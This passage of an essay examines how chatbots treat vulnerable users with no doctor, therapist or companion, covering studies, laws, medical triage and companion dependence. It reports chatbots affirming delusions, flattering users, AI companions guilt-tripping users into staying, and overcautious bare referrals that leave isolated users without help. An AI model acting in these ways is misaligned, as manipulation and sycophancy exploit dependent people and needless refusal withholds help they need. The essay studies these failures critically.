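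Real conversations also provide weak evidence that chatbots treat troubled users differently. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed the conversations of 110 people who talked to GPT-4.1 every week for four weeks. When users were distressed, the model asked fewer follow-up questions as the weeks went on. It also seemed to ask fewer questions of people with higher scores for depression, anxiety and loneliness, though the researchers treat that comparison as exploratory. They see questions as a useful check on a user's thinking. But the model could remember earlier conversations, so it may have asked fewer questions because it already knew more about the users.

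### A therapist's standard or no treatment

Whether a chatbot seems good enough for a vulnerable user depends on the standard used to judge it. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) judged chatbots by the rules for human therapists. They took these rules, such as not going along with a patient's delusions, from ten American and British clinical documents. They then wrote ten messages that someone with a serious symptom might send and checked whether each reply followed the rules.

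GPT-4o and the Llama 3.1 models replied appropriately less than 80% of the time, compared with 93% for 16 human therapists. The models did worst with delusions. When a user said he knew he was dead, none of them told him he was alive. Five chatbots that the public could use for therapy or support replied appropriately only about half the time. One of them, Noni, sympathised with the same user about his difficult feelings "after passing away". Each of these five received only ten messages, so their individual scores are rough. All the models date from April 2025 or earlier.

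ChatGPT can be better than no treatment and still fall short of the standard expected of a therapist. In the trial by Kuta and colleagues, its users became less depressed than people who got no treatment, at least on one questionnaire. In tests by Moore and colleagues, GPT-4o, which ran ChatGPT for much of 2024 and 2025, responded appropriately to delusions only about 45% of the time. The two studies may not have used the same version. Both results can be right, because the trial excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment, and few if any of its participants would have expressed delusions to the chatbot, such as the belief that they were dead.

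Therabot did better than a waiting list, but it had a similar advantage. Moore and colleagues point out that its trial excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis.

Holding chatbots to a therapist's standard has a problem too, because it doesn't show what would happen to someone who has no therapist. A reply that fails to correct a delusion might still be kinder and safer than leaving the person alone with it, or it might make the delusion stronger. Researchers could find out by comparing the chatbot with whoever the user would otherwise have turned to. An untrained relative would probably do better than GPT-4o on at least one of the ten messages, by telling the user that he was alive.

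Some studies have no comparison group, which makes their evidence weaker than a comparison with no treatment. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 299 American adults who used a model built by Slingshot AI, Ash's developer. After ten weeks, their depression had fallen by 0.93 standard deviations. But people can improve without a chatbot, as those on Therabot's waiting list did, so nobody can tell how much of the fall was due to the model.

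Researchers can test chatbots as rigorously for people with few alternatives as for anyone else. *GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression* (2025) describes a pilot trial with Afghan women that compared GPT-4 with both a waiting list and a simpler chatbot that acted as a supportive listener. The trial was small and the women chatted for only an hour, but including the simpler chatbot meant it could show more than a comparison with a waiting list alone.

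Language creates another gap in testing. Developers of software that screens chatbots for harmful content say it covers as many as 119 languages, but they rely heavily on machine translations of English examples. *HealMed* found that accuracy on machine-translated medical questions differed from accuracy on expert-checked ones by an average of 3.8 points in Swahili, 4.9 in Thai and 5.8 in Zulu. So a model's test score in Zulu may not show how well it understands questions as Zulu speakers would ask them.

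### What the law protects

American therapists need training and a licence, but when Moore and colleagues wrote in April 2025, a company could offer a therapy chatbot without either. Illinois brought in a law in August 2025, and California's law on companion chatbots took effect in January 2026. The European Union's AI Act has banned some ways of exploiting vulnerable people since February 2025.

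| Law | Whom it protects | What it does | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, therapy | Everyone | Stops AI from making treatment decisions or conducting therapy, but lets therapists use it for administrative work | Fines of up to $10,000 per violation |
| California, companion chatbots | Everyone, with extra rules for known minors | Requires a procedure for users who talk of suicide and a warning if users could mistake the chatbot for a person; minors also get reminders to take breaks | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
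| EU AI Act, exploitation | People who are vulnerable because of age, disability or their social or economic situation | Bans AI that exploits this to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm | Fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |

An Illinois law applies the therapist's standard to everyone, including people who can't get a therapist. Reason's *Maybe AI Therapists Will Suck. That Doesn't Mean We Should Ban Them* criticises the law for this. When Governor J.B. Pritzker announced the law, he said it would protect patients and the jobs of the state's mental health workers. The writer Greg Beato complained to Reason that officials hadn't mentioned how many people in Illinois went untreated because care was scarce and expensive. His objection is serious, but the law may have less effect than either side suggests, because someone in Illinois can still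 tell a general chatbot about her depression. That chatbot may be less suited to the job than one built for therapy.

California gives children who use chatbots more protection than adults. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human. That requirement doesn't cover a lonely man of 85 who talks to the chatbot all day, even if he is more confused than a 15-year-old would be. The rules on suicide cover users of all ages.

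The EU's ban lists people who are vulnerable because of old age, disability or poverty. It doesn't list isolation, although a court might count that as part of someone's social situation. The ban could apply to a chatbot that pressures a lonely pensioner into spending her savings, but probably not to one that gives her inaccurate medical advice because she writes poorly, since the company wouldn't be exploiting her weakness. Most of the failures that Poole-Dayan, Zhou, Gabriel and their colleagues measured are of this second kind.

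Lawsuits can cover more people than special rules do, but only after something has gone wrong. Eight American state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida sued in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. Their allegations include that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice, which can affect adults as much as children. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users. The courts haven't decided the claims, so it is too early to know whether the lawsuits will protect adults whom no special rule covers.

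Lawmakers have a practical reason to single out children. A company can ask for a customer's age, but to find out whether a customer is lonely or poor it would have to collect intimate information, and many older people would resent the question. The experiment by Williams and colleagues shows another danger, which is that a system that can identify susceptible users can also target them. It may be better to give every user the protections that a vulnerable one needs, at least when these are only a mild nuisance to other people, as a reminder to take a break is for a healthy adult.

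Utah has moved in the opposite direction from Illinois. In January 2026 it began a pilot that let the company Doctronic use AI to renew some routine prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. Doctors had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. The state presented the pilot partly as a way to improve access to care. The pilot applies the same standard to poor patients as to everyone else, but people who struggle to see a doctor have the most reason to use it.

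### Did "better than nothing" cause the gaps?

The gaps in behaviour have likely causes other than anyone deciding that vulnerable people deserve less, or that a poor chatbot is good enough for people who have nothing else. Models have much less text to learn from in Zulu than in English. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that models may pick up prejudice against non-native speakers from their training data, and that people who know little about a subject may reward answers that confirm their mistakes. A company that trains on users' ratings may just want satisfied customers.

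The argument does play a part in decisions to offer AI therapy. Moore and colleagues cite several research papers that justify AI therapists by the lack of access to care. Slingshot's chief executive, Daniel Cahn, makes a similar case for Ash, according to Reason, and engineers told Pugh much the same about their own products. But Cahn and the engineers were explaining why their products should exist, not saying that they would accept more errors when the users are poor. Slingshot's pilot had no comparison group, but early studies of many kinds of treatment lack one, so the scarcity of therapists may not have influenced that choice.

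Better evidence would be a company document that sets a lower accuracy threshold for a poor country, or a funder's decision to accept a weaker trial because patients had no doctor. Researchers could also ask officials to judge the same chatbot on the same test results, telling half of them that the users have therapists and the other half that they don't. If officials approved it more readily for people without therapists, that would show that scarcity lowers the standard they apply, but not that they were wrong to lower it.

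### When a lower threshold is right

Delaying a chatbot's release to make it safer can lead to more deaths. Suppose a diagnostic chatbot would prevent 40 deaths a year in a district without doctors and cause five, and another year of work would cut the five to one. If officials waited, 35 more people would die that year, so they would do better to release the chatbot and improve it while people used it. In a city with plenty of doctors, the same chatbot might prevent three deaths a year and cause five, so officials should wait there. They would be right to decide differently in the two places while valuing every patient's life equally.

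Drug regulators already accept this reasoning in emergencies. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the US Food and Drug Administration could authorise a treatment that "may be effective", a lower standard than for normal approval, if no adequate approved alternative was available. It could require doctors to tell patients about the treatment's status and report harm, and could withdraw the authorisation. A health service that used a chatbot on this basis would need similar arrangements to know whether the chatbot was preventing 40 deaths or causing them.

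The defence also depends on the chatbot doing some good for the people who will use it. The local models that Gabriel and colleagues tested were competent in English but about as useful as no answer in Hausa. Their test used 12 questions in each language and two raters. A health ministry could probably repeat it in a few weeks, so urgent need is a poor reason to skip it, even if it may justify skipping a two-year trial.

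Urgency gives officials a reason to accept less accuracy or less evidence, but not manipulation, because training a chatbot to flatter dependent users doesn't get it to a remote village any sooner. If a company has already built a safeguard against such flattery for customers in rich countries, the village's lack of doctors is a reason to include it, because nobody there is likely to notice the harm.

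## What a system should do when there is no professional to refer to

When a question is risky, chatbots often tell the user to see a professional. That is good advice for people who can follow it, but it does not help a woman with chest pain who lives a day's journey from a doctor. For her, the chatbot is a sole caregiver, because no human can meet the same need in time. Fuller advice could help her more, but mistakes in it would be more dangerous because no doctor will see her afterwards to correct them.

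More specific medical advice can be both more useful and more dangerous. For a small child with diarrhoea, "give plenty of fluids" is safe but vague. If the family has no packets of rehydration salts, six level teaspoons of sugar and half a teaspoon of salt in a litre of clean water will treat the dehydration, whichever germ caused it. But if a chatbot swapped the two amounts, the drink could kill the child.

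Telling people to see a doctor "to be safe" also treats the visit as free. Let *p* be the chance that an illness is serious, *b* the benefit of seeing a doctor if it is, and *c* the cost of the visit. The visit is worthwhile when *p* × *b* is greater than *c*, or in other words when

*p* > *c*/*b*

Suppose going to a clinic has a benefit of 1,000 points if the illness is serious. A parent who lives nearby loses 1 point by going, so she should go if the chance of serious illness is above 0.1%. A parent who lives a day away loses 20 points in wages, fares and danger on the road, so she should go if the chance is above 2%. If the chance is 1%, advice to go is right only for the first parent. If it is 10%, both should go.

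### Rules for professionals with nobody to refer to

Long before chatbots existed, psychologists in remote places faced the problem of having no one to refer clients to. The American Psychological Association (APA) normally expects its members to refer clients whose problems they aren't trained to treat, but Standard 2.01(d) of its ethics code makes an exception for clients who can't get appropriate services. A psychologist with "closely related prior training or experience" may treat such a client, but must make a reasonable effort to gain the missing competence through research, training, consultation or study. Georgia has adopted the same wording in its state rules (*Rule 510-4-02*, Justia).

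Standard 2.02, as quoted in Elite Learning's *Pennsylvania Psychology 15-Hour Ebook Continuing Education*, lets psychologists help in an emergency, even without related training, so that "services are not denied". They must stop as soon as the emergency ends or appropriate services become available.

Neither standard permits care merely because it is better than none. Outside emergencies, a shortage of psychologists doesn't allow just anyone to treat a client, and whoever does must work to become more competent. In an emergency, almost any psychologist may help, but only for a short time. Janet Schank and Thomas Skovholt, who interviewed psychologists in small communities for a study published in 1997, recommended a further safeguard for rural practice. They advised psychologists to discuss their cases regularly with colleagues, which even the only psychologist in a county can do by phone.

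It is unclear whether a chatbot's training counts as "closely related", because a developer can train a model on more psychology than anyone could read in a lifetime, but the model hasn't treated clients under supervision. Testing is a better guide to its competence, and the tests have to cover the user's own language and problem. The small models that Gabriel and colleagues tested would have seemed competent to anyone who tried them only in English.

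A psychologist is also personally accountable. APA's *Revised Code* (2024), a draft revision of the ethics code, calls the standards enforceable because an allegation can lead the APA's ethics committee or a regulator to open a case. A model has no licence that a regulator could revoke, and although people can sue its developer, a family in a remote village is unlikely to. A model may also repeat the same mistake with thousands of people before anyone notices, whereas a psychologist's bad judgement harms her own clients.

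### Which decisions to make, and in what order

A system should find out what is stopping the person from seeing a professional before it treats referral as impossible. In the West Health survey, some people turned to AI because they couldn't reach or afford a doctor, but many more just wanted a quick answer. Someone who can't afford a therapist may qualify for a public clinic or a reduced fee. Someone on a four-month waiting list should stay on it while using the chatbot. Someone who is afraid that a doctor will have them locked up needs accurate information about when doctors can do that. One question, such as "What has stopped you from seeing someone?", is often enough to tell these cases apart.

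That question should wait if there are signs of danger. Someone with crushing chest pain shouldn't have to explain her insurance first. A chatbot can't take her pulse, but it can ask about signs that she or someone with her can observe, such as whether she can finish a sentence without stopping for breath. It shouldn't wait for her to mention them, because many people in Bean and colleagues' experiment left out important details.

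The most useful action is often one that helps with several possible causes and does little harm if the guess about the cause is wrong. Rehydration, for example, works without a diagnosis. The action also has to be possible with what the person has. Someone without a monitor can't check blood pressure, but anyone with a phone can count breaths for a minute.

The person also needs to know how certain the advice is and what would change it. "Come back if it gets worse" leaves her to decide what counts as worse while she is frightened. A better instruction gives a sign, a time and an action, such as "If he hasn't passed urine by noon, set out for the clinic." Doctors call this safety-netting. It matters more for a sole caregiver because the user will have to discover any error in the first judgement.

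The system should keep looking for a human who can meet part of the need. A pharmacist may not be able to diagnose an infection but can often tell whether two medicines are dangerous together. A neighbour with a truck can cut a day's journey to three hours.

Follow-up is difficult for a chatbot that only replies when someone writes to it. A user who never returns may have recovered or died. Before the conversation ends, the system should therefore agree with her on a time to check again, and suggest that she set an alarm and tell another adult the plan. It should also ask later whether she has reached a professional, since the APA's emergency rule depends on knowing when other help becomes available.

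### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic, which makes Claude, rejects automatic referral. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses in training, gives the example of a rule that Claude should always recommend professional help when people discuss emotional topics. Anthropic worries that if it trained Claude to follow this rule even when it didn't help the person, Claude could learn to care more about "covering myself" than about meeting that person's needs. Users who just want to vent can ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help, as long as there are no signs of risk. But when someone's life is in danger, Claude should always direct users to emergency services or give basic safety information, even if the business that deployed it has restricted what it can discuss.

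One of Anthropic's reassurances to Claude doesn't apply to a sole caregiver. Anthropic tells Claude that it needn't act as the last line of defence against misuse, because Anthropic and the businesses that use Claude have their own safeguards. That is reasonable for misuse, but the usual safeguard against an honest mistake about a sick baby is a doctor who sees the baby later, and this family has no doctor.

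OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) was more cautious about professional advice. It told models to give information on medical, legal and financial questions, but to leave definitive advice to licensed professionals. In one example, a user gets dizzy on standing up. The approved answer explains that a sudden drop in blood pressure is the typical cause, suggests standing up slowly and describes when to see a doctor. Simply diagnosing him with the condition breaks the rule. But OpenAI also disapproved of telling a suicidal user that the chatbot isn't a therapist and that he should find one, so neither company considers a bare referral good enough.

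The gas leak example shows a drawback of this caution. In the approved answer, the user "might consider leaving the area immediately" and then contact emergency services or the gas provider. Someone who smells gas should leave, and a hedge meant to avoid sounding like an expert could make him hesitate. OpenAI was still right to reject the alternative, which gives the user several things to do in the kitchen before he leaves.

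OpenAI also ranks its rules by who can change them. The rule about imminent danger ranks highest, and nobody can override it in a conversation. The rule about licensed advice ranks lower, so a business that builds on the model can change it but an ordinary user can't. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same* reports that OpenAI's usage policies have also long restricted tailored advice that "requires a license" when no licensed professional is suitably involved. Under these rules, people who already have a professional involved may get the fullest advice, while a mother on her own gets a more general version.

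OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list later changes to the Model Spec, including a new section in August 2026 called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* records another update in October 2026, on subjects including human oversight and memory. Written rules don't guarantee behaviour, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the document as partly a target for future models. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against their developers' rules and found that GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's rules 79% of the time on average, but followed the rule about licensed advice less often.

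### What HealthBench measures

OpenAI's HealthBench tests several skills that a sole caregiver needs. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), OpenAI developed it with 262 doctors from 60 countries, and it contains 5,000 health conversations. *Medmarks* (2026) describes three of its seven themes that matter here: recognising emergencies, asking for the most useful missing information, and adapting an answer to local diseases and resources. HealthBench has 48,562 scoring criteria, about ten per conversation.

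Each criterion adds or subtracts points, and an answer's score is its total divided by the most it could have earned. An answer can therefore score well despite a dangerous omission. If urging immediate care is worth 10 points, a clear explanation 6 and asking the patient's age 4, an answer that only urges immediate care scores 50%, and so does one that explains clearly and asks the patient's age but never mentions that the patient is in danger.

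Early results show why average scores aren't enough. The best models' averages doubled within a year, but *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that their worst-case scores were about a third lower, and that they were unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for context. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant got better at handling emergencies, asking for context and explaining uncertainty. More than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, so even a rare failure to recognise an emergency could affect many people.

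The newer scores come mainly from HealthBench Professional, a harder test built around clinicians' work. In *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*, Becker's Physician Leadership reports scores of 59.0 for GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's product for clinicians, 48.1 for GPT-5.4 on its own, 47.0 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 43.7 for doctors with unlimited time and internet access. Since then, Claude Fable 5 has scored 66.0, according to LLM Stats' *HealthBench Professional*, and GPT-5.6 Sol has scored 60.5, according to LLM Reference's *HealthBench Professional*. The test includes the hardest conversations at 3.5 times their natural rate, so a score of 66 doesn't mean that a third of everyday answers are wrong.

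These results are impressive, but a frightened parent often can't examine the patient or spot a bad answer as a clinician can. For a sole caregiver, a more useful figure would be how often a model's worst answer misses an emergency. OpenAI could already calculate this from HealthBench, which includes 3,671 examples scored on 34 criteria that several doctors agreed were critical, including emergency referral.

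### A feverish baby at night

A mother might write at eleven at night that her baby is hot and won't settle, when she has no thermometer and the nearest clinic is a day's travel away.

If the system only told her to take the baby to a doctor, that might be the right advice, depending on his age. But she still wouldn't know whether to leave now or wait for the morning bus, what to do on the way, or what should worry her if she stays.

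An overconfident answer would tell her that he has a virus and will feel better after some paracetamol. This answer is dangerous because it would usually be correct. If 95 of every 100 feverish babies have a virus that passes, 95 parents will be pleased with the answer, and a developer that trains a system on their ratings will reinforce it. The other five may wait too long to get help. The World Health Organization (WHO) handbook on hospital care for children also advises against paracetamol for fever in babies under two months.

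A good answer starts by asking how old the baby is and whether he is feeding and waking normally. It can then follow the WHO's charts for health workers, which it should put into plain words. The charts count a baby as feverish if he feels hot, so checking for fever doesn't require a thermometer.

| What the mother reports | What she should do |
|---|---|
| He is under two months old | Set out as soon as she can travel safely, even if he has no other symptoms. Breastfeed him often and keep him warm on the way. |
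| He is older, but can't drink or breastfeed, vomits everything, has had a convulsion, has a stiff neck, or is unusually sleepy or hard to wake | Set out as soon as she can travel safely. |
| He is between two months and a year old and has none of these signs, but takes 50 or more breaths a minute while calm | Get him to a health worker as soon as possible, since he may have pneumonia and need antibiotics. |
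| He is older than two months and has none of these signs | Keep feeding him and check him through the night. Get him tested for malaria the next day if it occurs in the area. Set out if any of the signs above appears. |

For a six-week-old with a fever, a good answer urges his mother to get medical care more firmly than a bare referral would. It should also explain that the chatbot can't examine him or tell what is causing the fever, but that infections in babies this young can quickly become fatal. That gives her a reason to wake a neighbour who has a car.

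The system should also ask whether a trained health worker is closer than the clinic. A 2015 WHO guideline recommends hospital care for young babies with possible serious infections, but when families can't get to a hospital, it allows trained workers to treat many of these babies nearer home with gentamicin injections and oral amoxicillin. Trials in Africa and Asia had found that simpler courses of antibiotics worked about as well as a week of injections.

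The case is harder if the mother says she has some amoxicillin left over from an older child. The WHO's treatment for a severely ill baby combines amoxicillin with an injection, and a health worker chooses the dose after examining and weighing him. The chatbot should explain this and help her reach a nurse by phone. It shouldn't guess a dose or let her think that the amoxicillin makes the journey unnecessary. If no nurse answers, some doctors might still think a calculated dose was worth the risk. The WHO's guideline doesn't settle that question because it was written for health workers.

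### Anyone can claim to have no one else

A chatbot usually can't check whether someone has no doctor. If saying so gets fuller answers, people will lie about it to get information they shouldn't have, or just to avoid being told to see a doctor.

Anthropic suggests imagining that 1,000 different people have sent the same message and choosing the best response to all of them. Suppose a share *p* of them are telling the truth and would each gain *b* from the answer, while each of the others would do harm *h* with it. Answering does more good than harm if

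*p* > *h*/(*b* + *h*)

A list of danger signs in babies might have a benefit of 10 when the person asking is truthful and a harm of 0.1 when they aren't, so it is worth giving even if only 1% of the people asking are truthful. Instructions for using a drug that could easily kill might have the same benefit but a harm of 990, so 99% would have to be truthful, and a claim that anyone can easily make can't provide that much assurance.

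The system can give most of what the mother needs, like the list of danger signs, to everyone, including parents who live next door to a hospital, so it hardly matters whether her claim is true. Her circumstances should mainly affect the plan for when to travel, whom to call and what to do until then. If she is lying about the distance, she will get a plan that doesn't suit her, but she won't have gained anything dangerous.

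Users who sincerely but wrongly believe they have no one to turn to may be a bigger problem than users who lie about it. A teenager may believe that nobody can help him because he hasn't thought of the school nurse, and a depressed person may feel alone even with a sister in the next room. The system should believe them about how they feel but still ask who is nearby.

### What may change and what may not

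The scope and detail of a system's help should depend on what other help a person can get. The WHO's guideline for babies who can't reach a hospital is a good precedent. It allows a simpler treatment than a hospital would give, but only with evidence that the treatment works, trained people to deliver it, and follow-up.

Some people would apply the same rules whether or not a professional is available. Illinois's ban on AI therapy, for instance, makes no exception for people who can't get a therapist. A single standard is easier to enforce, and it stops companies from avoiding the rules by claiming that their customers have no alternative. But it also takes an option away from people who already have few.

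The objection is more convincing when the available model is poor. If a village can run only a small model with unreliable Hausa, that model should do less, however far away the doctor is. The best service there may be a fixed set of messages about danger signs, written by a nurse and checked by Hausa speakers.

A system should be just as honest when there is no professional to refer to, because someone who can't get a second opinion has no easy way to discover a lie. The hardest case for this view is a father who refuses to travel with a sick six-week-old. If the chatbot falsely told him that the baby would certainly die by morning, he might go, and the lie might save the baby's life. But the same system talks to many families, and if it frightens 50 of them into a day's journey for every baby who needed one, parents will learn to ignore it, including those whose babies are in real danger.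 Anthropic similarly argues that a lie that seems justified in one conversation can damage trust in all the others.

The chatbot can still try to persuade the father in many ways without lying or manipulating him. Anthropic allows Claude to appeal to people's emotions when the appeal is accurate and relevant, but not to create false urgency. The chatbot can tell him that babies this age can die of infections that look mild at first, and ask what would make the journey possible, since he may just be worried about leaving his other children.

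A system must always respond to danger, though how it responds can vary. OpenAI's model answer to a suicidal user gives the American crisis number and, in one version, tells people elsewhere to check their local health services. That advice doesn't help someone in a district with no such services. In that case, the chatbot should help the person get through the next few hours by asking who could come and sit with him and whether someone could take away anything he might use to hurt himself.

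## How a system should treat someone who has no other company, carer or teacher

Someone who gets through a bad night with a chatbot's help may start talking to it every evening. If she has nobody else, it becomes part of her daily life, and its maker takes on duties that a single emergency doesn't create.

### How dependence builds

Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, interviewed 16 people aged 18 to 26 who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI. Many had started because they were lonely. One had no family or friends near her university, and another said he needed to talk to someone but "no one was there". Their AI companions answered at any hour and asked for almost nothing in return. One man admitted that he never really asked his companion how she felt. Several were relieved that they no longer had to burden their friends. Huang, Stodolska and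 Sultana (2026), in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, found the same attractions in discussions on Reddit.

For some of the 16, the AI then began to crowd out other people. One woman's use grew from about two hours a day to the whole day. Another stopped joining calls with her friends and texted her companion every night until she fell asleep. Seven participants broke up with their AI, but five of them went back. One who tried to stay away compared it to taking drugs.

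Someone might not notice that an AI is replacing their human company. Suppose a man has five conversations a week with other people and adds seven with an AI. Over a year he drops four of the human ones because the AI is easier to talk to. He still has eight conversations a week, more than he started with, so he may feel fine, but he would have only one if the AI stopped working.

Developers can't prevent dependence just by making a system better at its job. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), people expressed dependence after they had told an AI companion about their problems and it had helped them.

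Dependence isn't inevitable, though. Two of Chen and Hiniker's participants lost interest once their exams were over or they were seeing more of their friends. The study included only people who had formed a romance with an AI, so it can't show how often ordinary use leads to dependence. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some studies link heavy use of companions to emotional dependence and less contact with people, while others find no measurable effect on dependence. Some users may need their companion badly. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a study in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped stop them from killing themselves. Taking a companion away from such users for the sake of their social lives could be dangerous.

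### Encouraging human contact

Scolding people for relying on an AI is likely to make things worse, because many are already ashamed of it. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants lied about his AI companion to friends who opposed AI, and another told nobody because he expected people to call him crazy. If the system scolds them too, they have nowhere left to speak openly. Giving heavy users colder replies would hurt them in much the same way.

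A system can take an interest in the people a user mentions. One woman in the study talked to an AI because she worried about boring her friends and family, but thought she probably should talk to them more. The AI could have asked which friend would mind least and helped her write the first message. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) cites early evidence that people can practise conversation skills with a chatbot and then use them with other people.

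Some AI companions pressure users to stay. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), which seems to describe some of the same participants as Chen and Hiniker's study, reports companions that told users they needed them and made their love conditional on the user's investment. One kept asking a woman to reassure it that she loved it. Users felt obliged to look after their companions and to stay. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis in which popular companions often answered goodbyes with appeals to guilt, hints that the user would miss something, or language suggesting that the user couldn't leave without permission. A lonely person may well stay when someone with friends waiting could laugh it off.

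A companion should therefore let people go when they say goodbye, and it shouldn't claim to be hurt in order to keep them. It may still start a conversation, as ElliQ does, since a depressed person might never start one herself. But it should do so for her benefit, for example to remind her that her sister is usually home on Sundays, and not because the company wants to reverse a fall in her usage.

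China has turned some of these principles into law. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that since 15 July 2026 providers may not design companions to replace real social interaction or induce addiction. The service must stop promptly when a user asks to leave. The largest fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), which is small for a company with millions of users, but regulators can also order the company to stop providing the service.

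### Honesty with someone who forgets

People should know when they are talking to a machine. Anthropic's constitution forbids Claude to deny being an AI to anyone who sincerely asks, and China's rules require companion services to tell users they aren't talking to a real person. But knowing this doesn't prevent attachment. Poonsiriwong and colleagues quote a married man who knew his companion was "just lines of code" and still felt broken after he deleted the app.

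People with dementia present a harder problem, because they may understand that the voice is a machine and then forget it within minutes. Robert Sparrow and Linda Sparrow objected to robot companions for such people in *In the Hands of Machines?* (2006), a paper on robots in aged care. They argued that a robot can't care about anyone, so an old person who feels loved by one is mistaken. People want to be loved and to have friends, and a false belief that they have these things doesn't satisfy that wish, however pleasant it feels. On this view, giving a lonely woman a robot so that she will feel loved deceives and wrongs her, even if she never finds out.

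Many people who enjoy a machine's company may not be deceived by it. People enjoy talking to dolls and dogs without believing they are understood, and a resident who strokes a robotic seal may know that it's a toy. But this doesn't resolve the worry about deception for a woman who really believes that the talking device on her shelf is her sister.

Another reply is that good dementia care already involves some untruths. If a widow keeps asking where her husband is, a carer who tells her each time that he is dead may make her grieve all over again. Day, James and colleagues interviewed people with dementia for *Do people with dementia find lies and deception in dementia care acceptable?* (2011), and the participants thought that lies could be acceptable if carers told them in the person's best interests. The study was small, but its evidence comes from people whom such lies affect.

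This second reply supports a carer who knows the widow and decides what to say to her on a particular day. It gives much less support to a company that programs thousands of devices to play along, because the company doesn't know her and earns more if she stays attached. A false belief can also do practical harm. A woman who thinks the machine is her sister might cook for it, or turn her real sister away because she believes her sister is already there.

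The system should probably never claim to be a person, but it shouldn't keep correcting her either. If she asks whether it is Ruth, it can say it's the talking machine on her shelf and ask her about Ruth. If the truth upsets her every time, her carers should ask whether she ought to have the device, rather than have it lie. They can also ask her early in the illness, while she can still decide, whether she would want a companion she might later mistake for a person.

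Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* reports that Chinese regulators' draft rules banned services that simulate family relationships for elderly users. According to Latham & Watkins' summary, the final rules apply that ban only to minors, and elderly users get guidance and prominent safety warnings. Those warnings are of little use to users who won't remember them.

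### The closure of Moxie

Moxie was a robot about a foot tall, with the voice of a boy of about eight. The company Embodied sold it for $799 to families with children aged five to ten, to help the children practise skills such as taking turns and managing their emotions. Longreads (2026), introducing a magazine report on robots for autistic and other neurodivergent children, describes such robots as patient companions available at all hours, which overworked therapists and exhausted parents can't be.

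In December 2024 Embodied, which made the Moxie robot for children, announced that it was closing. According to Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024), the company's lead investor had withdrawn at the last minute, and it couldn't afford refunds. It expected every Moxie to stop working, probably within days, because the robots depended on an AI system that Embodied ran in the cloud. Parents had to explain this to their children, and some posted videos of the children crying as they said goodbye.

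The servers ran longer than that, and former engineers used the time to build OpenMoxie, which lets a family run the robot from a home computer. Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release* told owners to install an update first, because the servers would shut down by 30 January 2025. It offered no customer support and referred questions to a Reddit forum and a TikTok video. Families who missed the update or couldn't follow the instructions still lost the robot. Jonas, Tanaka and Su (2026), in *Rip Moxie*, point out that companies carefully plan how people will bond with a social robot but give far less thought to how they will part. Moxie had no plan for parting, so parents had to handle it themselves.

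Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *I don't Want You to Die*, showed 72 American adults four minutes of these videos and asked who was responsible for the children's suffering. Participants named the company most often, but also parents, developers, marketers and the government. They split almost evenly on whether the service should have to continue after the company closed. Opponents mentioned business realities and the risk of unhealthy dependence. All the participants had just watched children sob over a robot, so people who hadn't seen the videos might be more opposed.

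### When adults lose a companion

Adults grieve for AI companions too. Poonsiriwong and colleagues analysed about 800 Reddit posts about companions that had changed or ended. Users who thought of the AI as a partner or relative tended to be the most distressed. Users who thought the change was reversible often kept trying to undo it. One kept reloading old conversations into a new version, knowing that "she will glitch, and die again". Users who had ended the relationship themselves showed more closure, though this may be because they were more ready to stop.

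*A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) argues that a shutdown is unlike most human losses because there is no illness beforehand, no gradual loss of contact and no chance of reunion. The same is true of a fatal car crash, but afterwards neighbours bring food and employers give time off. Grief for a chatbot gets little social recognition, and someone whose only companion was the chatbot may have nobody to tell.

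People with little money are often the first to lose a service. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, some users protested that they had lost a companion or a substitute for a therapist. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that OpenAI temporarily brought the old model back for paying users. *Regulating AI in Mental Health* (Tavory, 2024) quotes a message in which a support bot first called it a privilege to support a user, then told her that it would continue to offer its support "exclusively through our new premium version".

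Still, a provider can't promise that a product will never change. GPT-4o needed a correction after an update made it flatter users, and a company that finds its AI companion encouraging suicide should change it the same day. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for under-18s after a 14-year-old user killed himself. Some users called the loss "absolute hell", but Poonsiriwong and colleagues think the ban was much needed. A provider owes continued support to the people who depend on it, and it can give that support even when it has to withdraw the product.

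### What a provider should guarantee

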